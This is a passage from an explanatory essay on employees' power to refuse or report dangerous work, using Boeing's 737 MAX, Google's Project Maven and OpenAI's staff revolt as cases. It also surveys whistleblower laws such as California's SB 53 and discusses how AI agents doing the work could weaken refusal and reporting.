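*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, found that some representatives had failed to pass on important safety information. Business Jet Traveler describes a 2016 case in which a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not relay them to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. Boeing also did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, though no rule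 required Boeing to share the result.

In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorized representatives reported "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020). This is strong evidence of a widespread problem, but it doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision or whether it affected the approval of MCAS. After the crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on representatives in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

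Telling the FAA might not have been enough, either. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

The article in Machine Design argues that licensed engineers in charge of the design could well have prevented the crashes. Boeing's case weakens that argument because the law already required approval from qualified people acting for the regulator. A licence might have given them more to lose by approving a bad design, but their employer would still have controlled their pay and promotion. Boeing and the FAA also maintained that the certification had followed the rules. If they were right, it is unclear whether NSPE's duty to refuse would have applied, however dangerous the design was.

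In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the planes, recommended halting the production line because of safety problems and exhausted staff. He testified that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, the head of the 737 programme replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson retired in August. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to every director, but the board never answered. Investigators traced the crashes mainly to MCAS, which Pierson had not known about, so a pause in production might not have prevented them.

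In December 2020 Congress made it unlawful for a manufacturer's employees to interfere with authorized representatives and required the FAA to approve each representative, but Boeing still pays the ones who work there.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google's staff showed that employees can make their company refuse work they object to. Google had a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Thousands of employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

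The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, took a leading role, and in 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. The protest changed what Google did but did not stop the work, because several companies could provide image recognition.

Bloomberg reported that a small group of senior Google engineers also refused that year to build an air gap, which physically isolates computers. Google needed it for some secret government work, and postponed it after they refused. Engineers with rare skills had more individual power than the people who signed the letter. But by 2024 Google had an air-gapped cloud service approved for top secret American data, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build weapons.

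Google also became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a letter, so the two protests are not exactly alike.

AI staff used the threat of leaving most effectively at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Few companies could survive losing nine-tenths of their staff at once, so the employees could probably have stopped almost anything they opposed. But they used that power to overrule the board, which was meant to supervise Altman. Many also owned shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. Staff who own part of an AI developer have some of the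 same reasons to keep it growing as the cloud companies that invest in it.

### Which laws protect refusal?

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Many laws forbid dismissing someone for reporting misconduct, but fewer protect someone who refuses to take part in it.

| Law | Protects reports about | Protects refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal workplace safety law | hazards at work | a task that threatens the worker's own life or safety, when there is no time for an inspection |
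| California's general whistleblower law | violations of law | to take part in a violation of law |
| New York's general whistleblower law | violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | to take part in either |
| California's SB 53 | catastrophic danger from a frontier developer's work, or violations of the act | nothing |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | violations of the AI Act | nothing |

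The Supreme Court upheld the workplace safety rule in Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980), after two workers refused to step onto a wire screen through which a colleague had fallen to his death. The rule would not have helped Thiokol's engineers, because the danger was to the astronauts, not to them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific law protecting AI employees who report dangers. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company about a catastrophic danger, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. Contracts had been an obstacle to speaking out. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares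 if they would not promise never to criticise it, and the company abandoned the practice.

The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains models, or works for a contractor, may fall outside it. Other employees in California must rely on the general law, which covers violations of law but not dangers that are legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover AI workers nationwide.

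Securities law adds some protection at Anthropic, which became a public company in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, and the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a large case. An Anthropic engineer could use these rules if they believed the company's share offering document misdescribed its safety tests, but not if they thought the document was accurate and the model was dangerous.

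Whether an engineer is protected for refusing therefore depends heavily on where she works. In New York, an engineer who refuses to help release a model may have protection if she reasonably believes that it poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. In California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, she would have to show that the release would break a law. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so refusing to help violate that framework might be protected, but refusing to work on a dangerous model that the framework allowed would not be.

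Even the New York law protects only the engineer's job. Her employer must not punish her, but it may give the task to a colleague. A report to the attorney general at least reaches someone with legal power over the company.

### When AI agents do the work

An employer depends less on any particular engineer if AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do the same work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

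Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the research. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led. The share of code exaggerates how replaceable the engineers are, because writing code is only part of their work and AI may write more of the routine parts. The figures do not show that Anthropic could keep working if its staff refused.

If the trend continued, though, refusal would become much less effective. Suppose agents reduced the number of engineers needed for the job in the earlier example from four to one. Stopping it would then require all ten to refuse. If each had a 70% chance of refusing, the chance of stopping the job would fall from 65% to less than 3%.

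The company might use the agents to take on more projects instead, and still need every engineer to finish them. A mass refusal would then be expensive, but the company could drop its least important projects and continue with the one its staff objected to. A few people might also become harder to replace, such as those who control access to the main computing cluster. The company could reduce its dependence on them by giving several people the same access.

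Agents could weaken reporting too. A person who runs a safety test knows the result and can tell the attorney general. If an agent runs the test and summarises it for one manager, that manager may be the only person able to report the result, and only if they read it. Agents do leave detailed records that an investigator could use, but someone first has to give the investigator a reason to look.

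Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. The company notes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and that replacing those others with AI could remove a check on power. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic itself asks for help.

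A widely used model's refusal could be more effective than one engineer's, because every copy might refuse at once. But a company that wanted the work done could retrain the model, or use one that was never trained to refuse. Anthropic wrote the constitution and can change it, and no law requires a developer to train its agents to refuse anything on the public's behalf.
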